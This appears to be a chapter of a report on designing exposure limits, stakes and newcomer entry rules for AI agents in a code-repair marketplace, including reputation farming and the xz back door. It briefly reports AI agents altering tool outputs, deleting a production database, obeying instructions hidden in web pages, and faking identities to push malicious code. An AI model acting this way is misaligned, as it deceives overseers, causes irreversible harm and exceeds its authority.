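Many designs use simpler rules. *ERC-8259*, a draft Ethereum standard still under discussion, scores agents from 0 to 1,000 and adds a threat level from 0 to 4. A program following its rule would let an agent act if its score is above 700 and its threat level is at most 1, restrict it if its score is from 300 to 700, and reject it if its score is below 300 or its threat level is 3 or more. The draft doesn't assign an outcome to an agent with a score of 800 and a threat level of 2.

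Thresholds are easy to check and understand, and a principal knows exactly what its agent has to achieve. But if restricted agents could take $500 jobs and unrestricted ones $20,000 jobs, moving from 700 to 701 points would let a thief steal another $19,500. If the limit instead rose evenly from $0 to $20,000 over the whole scale, each point would raise the limit by $20. Someone farming reputation would have no particular score to aim for, and a small scoring error would do little harm to an honest agent.

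The draft also treats all scores of 400 alike. A contributor from Agent Health Monitor, a service that scores agents' wallets, objects that a 400 based on one observation means something different from a 400 based on 200 observations. He recommends publishing a confidence rating with the score, so that a lack of evidence doesn't look like bad evidence. The draft's proposer agreed, and still lists how to prevent reputation farming as an open question.

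If a gradual limit moves after every job, agents and clients can't plan, and an agent could exceed its limit halfway through a repair. Small bands are a reasonable compromise, especially if an agent moves up slowly and down quickly.

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule for raising and lowering an agent's authority across six levels. An agent rises one level after its score exceeds the top of its current level by a margin in three readings in a row. If the score drops by more than 0.10 between two readings, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, the agent falls immediately to the level that the new score supports. In 100 simulated histories with a sudden decline, this rule cut authority immediately, while a rule that required three readings to either raise or lower authority took two periods longer.

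But when the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 periods, the fast rule restricted authority in only four histories. Under the fast rule, agents held more authority than their scores supported for about 16 to 19 of the 20 periods, compared with about 10 under the slower rule. The fast rule reacts only to a large single drop, so an agent that slips a little each week never triggers it. The repair market should lower a limit whenever the current score no longer supports it, and keep the sudden-drop rule as an additional alarm.

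### Stakes that insure and stakes that buy a score

A stake gives a cheated client a fund to claim against, and clients often have few other remedies. For example, the 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limit the companies' liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*).

Hua and colleagues built a working system in which a stake insures clients. The principal deposits a reserve and registers a promise that a program can check, for example that its agent will email only people on a certain list. In one example the reserve is 1 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and each proven breach pays 0.1 ETH. A client who suspects a breach posts a bond and files a claim, and an independent verifier examines the agent's log. The client receives the payout and gets the bond back if the log shows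 a breach, and otherwise loses the bond to the principal.

The log has to be hard to falsify. Hua and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. In the insurance scheme, the software around the agent signs a fingerprint of the log after every entry and sends it to the client. If the principal can't produce a matching log within three days of the claim, the client wins. The scheme still relies on the principal to install the logging software properly.

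In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the scheme detected a breach in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. That rose to 79.8% when Hua and colleagues changed some of the agents' software to record permissions in a form a program could read. The scheme raised false alarms in about 7% of runs without a breach.

The size of the stake needed depends on the detection rate. For a stake alone to deter a $1,000 theft, it must exceed about $1,570 if thieves lose it 63.6% of the time, or $1,250 if they lose it 79.8% of the time. A deliberate thief would look for breaches that leave no trace, so the stake needed could be higher. False alarms hurt honest principals. If ordinary repairs produced them at the same rate and every client made a claim, an agent doing forty jobs a month would wrongly pay out about three times.

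The scheme also can't be used to judge whether a repair is good, because it covers only promises that a program can check. A reserve of 1 ETH pays ten claims, and later claimants have to wait for new deposits. Hua and colleagues warn that a principal could trigger breaches in its own sessions and drain the reserve before real clients file claims. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) addresses part of this problem by sorting harms in advance into those a deposit can settle automatically, those that need arbitration and those that are excluded.

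Fairness is a harder problem. Under the earlier assumptions, removing the one-period gain from a $20,000 job would take a stake of about $15,300. Tying up that sum for a month costs only about $130 at 10% a year, but a two-person firm may not have it or be able to borrow it, while a well-funded farmer can post it without difficulty. If the marketplace offered large jobs only to agents with large stakes, principals with money would get the work and the records that come with it. Stakes should therefore be one way to qualify for a job, alongside earned limits and jobs divided into stages.

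A stake is most harmful when it raises an agent's score. Suppose the farmer deposits $5,000, and this raises their agent's score enough to qualify it for $2,000 jobs. Fifty clients see the score and hire the agent in the same week, so $5,000 backs $100,000 of work. If the deposit served only as insurance, it would fully cover two of those jobs, and the marketplace would refuse a third until one of them was settled.

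The repair market can prevent this by counting stakes toward the limit but never toward the estimate of skill or honesty. *AgentCity* (2026) uses a similar separation. Its agents can't buy, trade or transfer reputation, and economic success can't directly increase it. In the table of steps, a $1,000 stake would raise the second limit from $750 to $1,250. The increase is only $500 because the marketplace proves half of all betrayals, and it ends when the principal withdraws the money.

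### Where reputation cannot discipline an agent

All of these limits assume that the principal has future business to lose, which isn't true on an agent's last job. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* lists such an "exit" among the standard ways to cheat. A seller that is leaving also avoids the restart cost. With the numbers used earlier, betrayal on a final job is profitable at any volume unless the stake is at least 77% of that volume.

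Announcing an agent's closing date can weaken its incentive to behave well even before its last job. If everyone knows an agent will close in December, clients may refuse to trust it with December's work. November's jobs then become the last ones that matter, and the same reasoning applies to them. When a principal gives notice, the marketplace can lower the agent's limit and hold the principal's stake and final payments until clients have had time to complain. A principal who plans to steal won't give notice, so the ordinary limit has to be low enough for the marketplace to survive an unannounced exit.

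Some prizes are worth more than all the future income an agent could lose. A principal that earns $1,600 a month and discounts future income by 2% a month has a business worth about $80,000 today. Even the certain loss of that business wouldn't outweigh access to an account that holds $1 million. The prize may also be something other than money from the marketplace. Somebody spent years making useful contributions to the xz Utils software in order to plant a back door in it. A longer record gives no protection against such a principal, so the client has to restrict what the agent can reach.

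Other agents are indifferent to future business. Hua and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database, though it had nothing to gain by doing so. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page doesn't compare what it could steal now with the income it would lose later. The threat of lost business can influence such agents only through their principals.

An exposure limit can still contain the damage in all three cases if software enforces it. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) sets budget ceilings for different classes of agent but leaves the means of enforcing them to later work. In the repair market, enforcing a $750 limit would require a wallet that blocks larger payments, a password that opens only the job's files, and a backup the agent can't delete.

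## Letting newcomers earn a first record

The repair market's exposure limits start at $0 because an agent with no record has nothing to lose. An honest newcomer's agent therefore needs a record to get work but can only build one by working. A client with a $20 date fault has little reason to hire an agent with no record when one with 200 verified repairs charges the same. If every client reasons this way, nobody finds out whether the newcomer does better work.

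### Why free names make newcomers pay

A marketplace might hope to trust newcomers until they misbehave. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed why this fails when anyone can take a new name at no cost. In their model, a large population meets in random pairs, round after round, and newcomers replace those who leave. In each pair, both sides choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up what has happened under each name. The argument then runs as follows:

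1. If nobody can change names, cooperation is easy to sustain. Everyone cooperates with newcomers and punishes only those who misbehaved in the previous round. Cheating gains 1 now and costs 2 in the next round.
2. If names are free, a cheat drops its name and returns as a newcomer, and everyone cooperates with it again. The punishment never arrives.
3. A collective threat could work instead. If a single betrayal made everyone stop cooperating for good, nobody would want to betray. But in a large population somebody soon makes a mistake or enjoys causing trouble, and then all cooperation ends.
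4. The remaining option is to make a new name worth less than an old one. Under a convention that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues, newcomers cooperate while veterans sometimes cheat them. Veterans then treat one another well, because a veteran that broke the rules would have to start again and pay the dues a second time.
5. When the population is large and mistakes are rare but never absent, no stable convention does much better.

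The last step follows because veterans must do enough better than newcomers, on average, to make a fresh start unattractive, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans rather than destroy it. If a tenth of the participants leave in each round, veterans have to exploit the newcomers they meet in about 58% of rounds, which lowers the population's average gain by about 5%.

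Dues take milder forms in real markets. Friedman and Resnick mention new eBay sellers who accept lower prices, and traders of *Magic* game cards, among whom the one without a reputation sends a card first and hopes the veteran will send one in return.

Suppose a newcomer to the repair market has to do 30 probation jobs at a profit of $2 each instead of $10, which costs it $240. A cheat that loses its name has to pay that again, so probation deters betrayals worth up to $240, or $120 if clients can prove only half of them. But probation also costs every 100 honest entrants a total of $24,000.

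Larger prizes would require far too long a probation. For customer data worth $10,000, probation would have to last 1,250 jobs at $8 each, or 31 months at forty jobs a month. The repair market's steps impose the same kind of cost. A principal at the third step would lose $5,700 by starting again, and an honest newcomer earns exactly that much less than an equally good veteran during the six months it takes to get there. As long as deterrence comes from the cost of starting again, honest newcomers must pay that full cost too.

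Collecting dues through lower prices is more efficient than giving newcomers less work. If newcomers charge $8 less per job, clients gain what newcomers lose, whereas nobody gains when newcomers get less work. Friedman and Resnick therefore consider slow starts, in which newcomers stick to small stakes, less efficient than a plain transfer. But their model leaves out differences in skill that clients would need to discover. Small jobs in a real market also provide evidence of competence, so some of the waiting would be necessary even if everyone were honest.

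### Names that cannot be replaced

An entry fee is the simplest way to make a new name expensive. Friedman and Resnick like it in principle because the money goes to someone instead of disappearing, but it works poorly when participants differ in wealth. In their example, a dollar matters a hundred times as much to poor participants as to wealthy ones, so a fee large enough to stop the wealthy from cheating and returning under a new name keeps the poor out.

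Their preferred remedy is a name that its holder cannot replace. An intermediary gives each person at most one special identifier for each "arena", such as a marketplace or a group of support forums. People can still use ordinary pseudonyms, but others treat these with suspicion, so honest participants choose the special identifier. Newcomers who use it can expect good treatment from the start.

The intermediary doesn't need to know who is behind which identifier if it uses a blind signature, which Friedman and Resnick explain with an analogy to carbon paper. An applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has never applied before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet. The applicant can then show others a signed pseudonym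 that the intermediary has never seen. In practice, encryption replaces the envelope.

This approach has drawbacks. Applicants need a real identity that the intermediary can verify, which excludes anyone without one. A cheat can borrow someone else's identity to get a new pseudonym, and a company that runs agents could set up a subsidiary to do the same. Competing intermediaries would have to share their lists of applicants, so there will probably be only one intermediary. A broad arena makes misconduct harder to escape but links activities that people have good reasons to keep separate. Permanence hurts a principal with an undeserved bad record, who can't start again and has to rely on appeals. If even the intermediary can't connect a pseudonym to a person, a cheated client has nobody to sue.

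Using the repair market's identity checker gives up some of that privacy, but it lets the marketplace ban a proven cheat permanently. The threat of a ban then deters cheating in place of dues, so newcomers no longer have to suffer to keep veterans honest, though they still have to show that they can repair code. Newcomers can't avoid dues on an open registry with no identity checks.

### What a first job is worth

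A client who tries out a newcomer has to explain the job, check the result more closely and risk a missed deadline, even when the newcomer is honest. Once the client's report is public, every other client can use it for free, and a newcomer who did well can charge more. The client who took the risk keeps little of the benefit, so clients try fewer newcomers than would be good for the market as a whole.

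Pallais tested this on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work, in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2013 working paper; *American Economic Review*, 2014). Pallais advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs to workers who asked for no more than $3 an hour, and hired 952 of the 3,767 applicants at random. About three quarters of those hired had never had a job on the site. Each worker who did the job received a public rating from one to five, based on measured speed, accuracy and punctuality. Most comments said only that the person had been a pleasure to work with, but some highly rated workers got a detailed account of their performance.

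| Workers without earlier jobs, in the next two months | Not hired by Pallais | Hired, with a brief comment |
|---|---|---|
| Found any other job on the site | 12% | 30% |
| Average earnings | About $10 | About $27 |

Being hired raised earnings by about $20 over those two months for experienced and inexperienced workers together. The average hire had cost $16.64. The gain had reached about $66 after six months.

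Information about how workers performed seems to have mattered more than the hiring itself. In the week when other employers could see that Pallais had hired someone but not how the person had done, those workers were no more likely than the rest to find other jobs. They became more likely to once the ratings appeared. Accurate information could also hurt workers. Among those rated four or five, a detailed comment lowered earnings by about $35 if it revealed a missed deadline and raised them by $24 if it revealed a met one.

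Pallais compared 74 job categories and estimated that total employment rose by about 950 hours a week. That is nearly as much as the 1,010 extra hours that the hired group worked, so these workers seem to have taken little work from others. Even under cautious assumptions, the benefits over six months exceeded the costs by more than $2,700, although nobody used the data the workers had typed in. The employment estimate is less secure than the results for individual workers, because Pallais randomised which workers were hired, not which categories the hiring affected.

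Some of the experiment's findings may not carry over to AI agents. A person can be a newcomer to oDesk only so many times, whereas a principal can register a thousand agents in an afternoon and collect most of the free chances. A typist rated in July is still the same typist in August, but an agent may have a different model by then, so its rating may no longer describe it. More is also known in advance about an agent that runs a well-known model than about an unknown person, so its first job may reveal less. Most importantly, there was little to steal in a data-entry job, so the experiment is good evidence about discovering ability and reliability but no evidence about imitators.

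Newcomers could in theory win their first job by charging less, but Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025) report in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* that few freelancers do. Their survey suggests this is because novices are unsure of their own ability and think employers read a low wage as a sign of poor work. An agent's principal could have the same worries. A discount also has limited force. An agent that repairs a date fault for free saves the client only $20, which is poor compensation if the website stays down over a weekend.

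### When quality control drives newcomers away

Wikipedia's history suggests that a community can discourage newcomers by protecting itself efficiently. The number of active editors grew to 56,400 in March 2007 and then began a long decline. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) attributes much of the decline to the defences that Wikipedia built while it was growing rapidly. Volunteers wrote programs to find and undo bad edits. One of these programs, ClueBot NG, came to reject more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. By mid-2008, three quarters of new users received their first message from an automated tool, and many of those messages were warnings.

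Halfaker and colleagues examined whether Wikipedia was rejecting more of newcomers' edits because the newcomers were getting worse. They looked at "desirable newcomers", whose first few edits showed that they were trying to help, and counted them as surviving if they were still editing at least two months later. The proportion of newcomers who were desirable held steady, but Wikipedia rejected more of their edits and fewer of these newcomers survived. Desirable newcomers were more likely to leave if their edits were rejected, especially if an automated tool did the rejecting.

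The study of these newcomers was observational, so part of the pattern may have other causes. For example, beginners had fewer easy articles to write as the encyclopedia filled up. AI agents also differ from volunteers, since a curt message doesn't discourage a program, and a principal who earns money from each job will put up with more than someone who edits for pleasure. But a principal can still conclude that entry isn't worth the trouble.

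The repair market's own tests could do similar damage. If they wrongly reject 2% of good repairs, about 18% of careful newcomers will have at least one good repair rejected in their first ten jobs. A failure lowers an agent's estimated success rate most during those early jobs, so a marketplace with limited staff should recheck newcomers' failures before anyone else's.

### Ratings as a barrier to entry

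Accurate ratings can keep newcomers out even when nobody rejects their work unfairly. Vellodi (2026), in *Ratings design and Barriers to Entry*, models a market in which firms pay to enter without knowing whether they are good. Prices are fixed, each firm can serve only so many customers, and customers use ratings to choose. A new firm has much to gain from reviews, because a few good ones can bring it all the customers it can serve. A fully booked, top-rated firm gains nothing from another good review and can lose from a bad one. But if the rating system publishes everything, the top-rated firms get most of the customers and therefore most of the reviews. New firms wait longer for income, fewer enter, and customers end up competing for places at the good firms.

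Among the policies Vellodi studies, customers do best under a kind of tenure. Once a firm's rating is high enough, the system stops counting its reviews, and the firm permanently keeps its rating and its full order book. Some bad firms get tenure by luck, but the model's customers gain more from the extra entrants than they lose from those firms.

This is a theoretical result, and it reverses when prices can adjust. Popular firms then charge more, new firms attract customers by charging less, and publishing every review becomes the best policy. Agents in the repair market set their own prices, so the version with adjustable prices seems to fit it better, though human novices are reluctant to offer discounts, which suggests that prices may adjust only partly. Tenure would also be reckless for AI agents. Vellodi assumes that a firm's quality never changes, but an agent's can change overnight,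 and an imitator with tenure could behave badly without losing its rating.

The marketplace can get some of the benefit without hiding any failures. It can treat all scores above 0.95 as one band, as suggested earlier, and rotate the agents in that band in its search results, so that a veteran's two-thousandth good review brings in no extra customers. A newcomer that reaches the band competes on equal terms, and an agent whose work declines still drops out of it.

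### Seven ways in

Chishti and colleagues suggest that new agents could post higher stakes, start with tasks in a sealed-off environment, or complete demonstration tasks. They note that nobody has yet tested which balance works best. The table compares a wider set of entry routes, and its last column applies the principle that an agent earns standing only through acts that someone independent has verified.

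| Entry route | Cost to an honest entrant | What others learn | Who is shut out | Is it earned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small real jobs | Weeks or months of low profit | Skill at small jobs | Principals that can't afford the wait | Yes |
| Supervised trial | Some unpaid work, plus any fee for the supervisor | Skill, and conduct under observation | Entrants who can't find a supervisor | Yes |
| Standard test | The cost of running the agent | Skill at whatever the test covers | Specialists in other work | Only as evidence of skill |
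| Sponsor who shares liability | A share of earnings | The sponsor's opinion | Entrants without connections | No, the sponsor assigns it |
| Refundable deposit | Interest on the money | Almost nothing | Principals without savings or credit | No, the principal buys it |
| Imported record | Very little | Whatever another marketplace verified | Beginners, and agents whose past clients insist on secrecy | Yes, if the new marketplace can check the acts |
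| Reserved jobs given at random | Waiting for the draw | Skill at ordinary jobs | Nobody permanently, but some wait a long time | The job is a gift, but the record from it is earned |

*Small jobs and deposits* can deter the same betrayal, but a deposit can cost an honest newcomer much less. Probation on small jobs worth $240 costs every honest newcomer $240. A $240 deposit costs an honest firm about $2 a month at an interest rate of 10% a year, and the principal forfeits it after proven misconduct. Deposits require someone to judge misconduct. The repair market has such a judge, but an open registry may not. The marketplace could let each newcomer choose between probation and a deposit, so that a firm without $240 to spare isn't excluded.

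*Standard tests* are cheap, but passing them may not bring in clients. When Pallais ran the experiment, oDesk offered about 300 skills tests. The applicants without experience had already passed an average of 2.7 tests and applied for about 23 jobs without getting one. Pallais suggests that tests can't show dedication or reliability. The marketplace could use a good test result to raise its starting estimate of an agent's success rate, while leaving the number of verified jobs at zero.

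*Supervised trials* suit specialists. Future clients would learn little about an agent built to repair payment systems from a record of forty corrected dates. Under the success rates assumed earlier, one hard repair provides as much evidence as between eleven and twelve ordinary ones. The specialist could do a hard repair on a copy of a real system while an engineer watches. A clean trial is weak evidence of honesty, as with any test that an agent recognises.

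*Sponsors* already exist in human markets. On oDesk, established workers ran agencies that vouched for beginners in return for part of their pay. Pallais describes research by Stanton and Thomas, which found that beginners in agencies were much more likely to get a first job and earned more in it, but that the advantage disappeared once they had their own ratings. A sponsor's recommendation is more credible if the sponsor loses something when it is wrong. In the repair market, a principal with a $750 limit could lend $100 of it to a newcomer, which would leave $650 for its own agent and make the sponsor liable for the first $100 of any loss. The loan would let the newcomer take on work without giving it any of the sponsor's record.

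*Imported records* spare an experienced agent from starting again in every marketplace. The repair market should import verified acts rather than scores, because another marketplace's score may measure something else. It should get the complete history directly from the other marketplace, since an agent that supplies its own can leave out the failures. As with a record carried across a model update, the repair market can measure how well results from the other marketplace predict its own results, and count each imported job as the corresponding fraction of a local one.

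*Reserved jobs* come closest to what Pallais did. Suppose the repair market handles 10,000 jobs a month at $20 each and reserves 5% of them for newcomers chosen at random. Those 500 jobs give 50 newcomers ten each. If newcomers succeed at 94.5% of jobs and careful veterans at 99%, clients see about 23 extra failures a month, which cost about $450 to have redone by someone else. One $50 audit per newcomer adds $2,500. The total is about $2,950 a month, which is $59 per newcomer and 1.5% of what clients spend. Ten successes in ten jobs would raise the probability that an agent is careful from 50% to 72%.

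Every client can use the resulting records, so a small charge on all jobs is fairer than leaving the cost with the clients who happen to get a newcomer. The draw should include only clients who have agreed to take part, and the marketplace could promise them a free second repair if the first one fails.

The $59 leaves out a cost of treating newcomers well. If each new name brings ten jobs at $10 profit each, a cheat can make $100 by abandoning its old name for a new one. A marketplace that knows its principals can enter each one in the draw only once, however many agents they run. Where the principals are unknown, generous reserved jobs would stop dues from deterring cheats, and newcomers will need deposits or a long run of small jobs.

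### Measuring fairness to newcomers

Fairness to newcomers can mean treating agents equally when the evidence about them is equal. An agent with forty verified repairs should get the same offers whether its principal joined last month or three years ago. A marketplace can check this in its own data by comparing agents with similar records and different joining dates. Fairness can't mean giving a newcomer a veteran's jobs on the first day, because clients have much less evidence about the newcomer.

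Even a marketplace that passes this check could make the evidence too slow or too expensive to acquire, so it should also measure the way in:

- **Time to a first verified job.** This is the median number of days from registration, with entrants who gave up included among those who never got a job.
- **Cost of a first verified job.** The total includes fees, interest on deposits, the cost of running the agent on tests and trials, and any profit given up through discounts.
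- **Time and money to parity.** Parity is the point at which a newcomer earns as much as veterans with the same audited success rate at the same kind of work. With the repair market's steps, it takes six months and $5,700.
- **Good entrants lost.** This is the share of capable, honest newcomers who leave before they reach parity.

Measures of how quickly newcomers reach parity can be misleading if they leave out the entrants who left. If 20 of 100 good newcomers reach parity in two months and the other 80 give up, the average time is two months, but it covers only the 20 who stayed.

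Entrants who quit before doing a job leave no evidence of how good they were. Reserved jobs help because the marketplace assigns them at random, so the recipients' results estimate the quality of everyone in the draw. The marketplace can then follow the good recipients, as Halfaker and colleagues followed Wikipedia's desirable newcomers, and count how many are still working two months later. If the quality of entrants holds steady but fewer of the good ones stay, the marketplace should check whether clients have posted fewer jobs and, if they haven't, suspect its own rules.

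The same figures can show whether the entry routes favour some principals over others. Suppose firms that post a deposit reach parity in one month, while equally good firms without savings take six. The deposit route then gives firms with savings a five-month lead, which the marketplace could reduce by giving firms without deposits more places in the draw for reserved jobs.

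## Keeping the newcomer route from being farmed

Small first jobs, low deposits and reserved places make entry easy for an honest newcomer, but a farmer can use them again with each new identity. The repair market might let each new agent take on $20 of work at a time, since most clients could bear a loss that small. If a new identity costs $0.05 and a thief can steal half of what clients entrust to it, a farmer who registers 1,000 identities pays $50 and can steal $10,000.

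With *N* identities at a cost of *c* each, an entry limit of *L* and a stealable share of *s*, the farmer's profit is:

*N*(*sL* − *c*)

Lowering the marketplace's limit does little to stop farming because the farmer can choose how many identities to use. Cutting the limit to $1 would still leave a profit of $450. At five cents a name, the theft becomes unprofitable only when the limit falls to ten cents, which is too low for any repair job. Raising the cost of an identity above $10 would also make the theft unprofitable, but every honest newcomer would have to pay it too.

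The farmer does need clients to hire all these agents, and 1,000 jobs is a tenth of what the repair market handles in a month. That may slow the theft but doesn't make it unprofitable.

### When honest work pays for the farm

Making newcomers do real work first doesn't necessarily deter a farmer either. Suppose a simple repair pays a newcomer $10 and costs $4 in computing. An agent that does 50 honest jobs earns its principal $300. Under the steps set out earlier, its exposure limit also rises to $300, with $150 from the first forty jobs and $15 from each of the next ten. If half of that limit is stealable, the agent can then steal $150. Fifty such agents would earn the farmer $15,000 from honest repairs and could then steal $7,500.

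Probation deters betrayal by making newcomers earn less than veterans, but a farmer can still profit on lower pay. The farmer would lose money on the 50 jobs only if the marketplace kept the fee below $4, and then honest newcomers would lose money too.

Still, the clients in this example have received 2,500 sound repairs. If honest work keeps paying better than betrayal, the farmer may never betray anyone, and the marketplace has gained a supplier. The danger arises if the limit is allowed to rise above what the farmer would forfeit by betraying a client.

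### Patience in open-source software

Open-source projects publish their code and accept changes from strangers. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how one contributor did real work for such a project and then betrayed it. An account called Jia Tan sent its first harmless patch to xz Utils, a widely used set of file-compression tools, in October 2021. In spring 2022, other accounts began to complain about slow progress and pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024, the account added a hidden back door that would have let an attacker run commands on many Linux computers. An engineer found it about a month later.

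The back door and the useful patches are documented, but the motives behind the early work are inferred. The timeline describes the complaining accounts as likely fakes, because many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet. It also lists a few technical changes from 2023 that helped the attack but might have been innocent. The most natural explanation is that the attack was planned from the beginning, though nothing in the patches proves when the plan was made.

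The account gained influence over the project's bug reports as well as its code. From November 2022, bug reports went to an address that Collin and Jia Tan shared, and in March 2023 Jia Tan changed the settings of a Google testing service to send Jia Tan the bugs it found. A marketplace should therefore never give an agent or its principal any control over complaints about the agent or tests of it, however high the agent's standing.

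In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Incident Report* that an AI agent under test had created fake identities to pressure a real maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. The institute cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

Claims that AI agents are farming reputations in open source rest on weaker evidence. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that a maintainer of the PouchDB database received an email from an agent calling itself Kai Gritun. The agent said it was an autonomous AI with at least six accepted contributions to OpenClaw and was looking for more projects. The maintainer's employer, the security company Socket, warned that agents submitting large numbers of changes could make future attacks possible. But an honest business looking for clients would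 also cite its past work, so the email is poor evidence of a planned betrayal.

A flood of submissions isn't evidence of farming. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* says that most contributors act in good faith, and that some want to learn or improve their careers. But large numbers of poor submissions use up the attention that maintainers need to spot a dangerous one. In Axios's *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), maintainers said that AI-written security reports were swamping them, many with errors and too little detail. The curl project stopped paying rewards for bug reports after it received too many AI-generated ones, each of which took hours to check.

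### Capping principals and taking deposits

The repair market faces both *quick theft*, in which 1,000 new identities steal at once, and *patient theft*, in which fifty agents each do 50 real jobs first. A cap per principal is effective against both. If all of a principal's agents share one $20 entry limit, 1,000 identities can steal $10 in total. Fifty agents that have done 50 jobs each can steal $150 instead of $7,500 if they share a $300 limit. The honest two-person firm has only one agent, so the only added requirement is an identity check.

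The farmer's next move is to collect principals. If people will lend their names for $8 each, the farmer still makes $1.95 per name from the quick theft. The farmer may not need to pay anyone, because an attacker can also compromise other parties' agents and act through them, as Reid and colleagues point out. If principals don't have to confirm new agents, a competitor could also use up the newcomer's cap by registering agents in its name.

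GitHub introduced a similar cap in June 2026. Projects can now limit how many proposed changes an outside contributor has open at once, and changes proposed by the contributor's AI agents count towards that limit (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). GitHub concedes in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that the cap does nothing about someone who submits changes to hundreds of projects. It also plans to let projects exempt contributors automatically, using signs such as an older account or one accepted change, but Jia Tan had an accepted change within four months.

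A refundable deposit makes each identity expensive only for a thief. If the marketplace proves half of all betrayals, a thief loses an average of $12.50 from a $25 deposit, which is more than the $10 it can steal. A thief that tried this quick theft with 1,000 identities would lose about $2,550, including the price of the identities. An honest newcomer gives up about 21 cents a month in interest. But the deposit does little against a patient theft of $150 unless the deposit grows with the limit, or the agent has come to value its standing enough to protect it.

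Deposits also attract dishonest clients. If the whole $25 went to the client, someone could hire newcomers for $10 each and accuse them all of theft. The marketplace should pay clients only for losses they can prove, and require bonds from claimants, as the insurance scheme described earlier does.

AgentValve, which reserves trust for each payment, charges newcomers a fee instead. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, a new provider might pay a nonrefundable $20 for $20 of starting trust. The quick theft would then cost $20,000 and bring in $10,000, so it would lose money even if nobody proved misconduct. But honest newcomers have to pay the fee too. The rules also let a competitor sabotage a newcomer. The competitor could register as a new buyer, hire the newcomer for $20 and complain about the work, which would wipe out the newcomer's starting trust. The newcomer would keep the payment but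 might have to pay the fee again.

### A loss budget and a random draw

All these rules depend on estimates, such as how much a borrowed name costs or how often the marketplace can prove a theft. A budget for total losses protects clients when the estimates are wrong. Suppose the repair market lets newcomers hold no more than $2,000 of clients' work at a time, enough for 100 newcomers at $20 each. The farmer could then steal at most $1,000 at once, or 0.5% of what clients spend in a month. That theft would still be very profitable, since 100 identities cost $5. A patient farmer can also avoid the budget by waiting until its agents leave the entry stage.

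An honest newcomer has to wait whenever the budget is full, and someone may fill it on purpose. The farmer, or an established repairer who dislikes competition, could register 100 agents for $5, leave them idle and shut everyone else out. A refundable deposit barely discourages this, because idle agents do nothing wrong and the blocker gets the deposit back. Deposits totaling $2,500 would cost the blocker about $21 a month in interest. Under AgentValve, which also limits the trust available to newcomers, the blocker would lose $2,000 in fees.

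The marketplace can count only jobs in progress towards the budget, and take back the place of any newcomer that does no work for a week. After a series of thefts, slowing admissions is safer than stopping them. If the marketplace stopped admitting anyone once losses reached $1,000, a rival could deliberately cause those losses to keep newcomers out. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic limits on how fast agents can act and how much they can spend, but say that choosing the thresholds is difficult. They also advise organisations to set their own rules for unknown agents, including when to withdraw, so a cautious client need not rely on the marketplace's budget.

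Random assignment makes staged jobs much harder to use. Suppose the farmer posts 10% of the jobs in the newcomers' draw and controls 10% of the checkers. If the marketplace assigns jobs and checkers at random, about five of an agent's 50 jobs will come from the farmer's own clients. If checkers look at half of all jobs, only one job in 200 will have both a false client and a false checker.

The draw has to give each principal one chance, however many identities it runs. Suppose instead that 50 honest newcomers and the farmer's 1,000 identities all have an equal chance at the market's 500 reserved jobs. The farmer gets about 476 of them, worth $4,760 to a thief, and the honest newcomers share the other 24. With one chance per principal, the farmer gets about ten jobs.

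A draw gives honest newcomers less choice of work, so a specialist in payment systems may be assigned a date fault. But if agents can decline jobs freely, the farmer's agent can keep declining until it draws one of the farmer's own clients, which takes about ten draws. Agents should therefore declare the kinds of work they do before the draw, and lose their turn if they refuse a job of that kind. Neither the draw nor these rules affect the patient theft, because the farmer in that case will work for anyone.

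### Slower and more varied records

An agent that farms reputation through client accounts it controls can stage 50 jobs in a few minutes. If the marketplace credits at most two jobs a day, building the same record takes 25 days, which gives real clients time to complain and auditors time to compare accounts. An honest agent that does 40 jobs a month rarely loses credit under this rule, but one that wins 30 jobs in a busy week gets credit for only 14.

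The delay costs a farmer little, because 1,000 identities can wait at the same time. Delaying a $150 theft by 25 days costs about $1 at 10% annual interest. Anduin does not estimate what faking distinct days would cost. A rule that rewards age also creates a market in old accounts, since someone can register names today, give them a little work and sell them next year.

A farmer can also cheaply evade a rule that gives less credit for repeat jobs from the same client. Under the earlier formula, with a correlation of 0.1, fifty jobs for one client count as about 8.5 independent jobs. If the farmer spreads them over fifty false clients, they count as fifty, and the 49 extra names cost $2.45. A rule that gives less credit for repeated tasks is a little harder to evade, because the farmer has to invent and repair different faults.

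The formula's ceiling of ten jobs can hurt an honest newcomer with one loyal client more than it hurts the farmer. The marketplace could relax the discount for clients whose independence it has checked. It should also apply the discount only to successes. If a client's repeated complaints counted for less and less, an agent could keep cheating that client with less damage to its record each time.

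### Sponsors who share the loss

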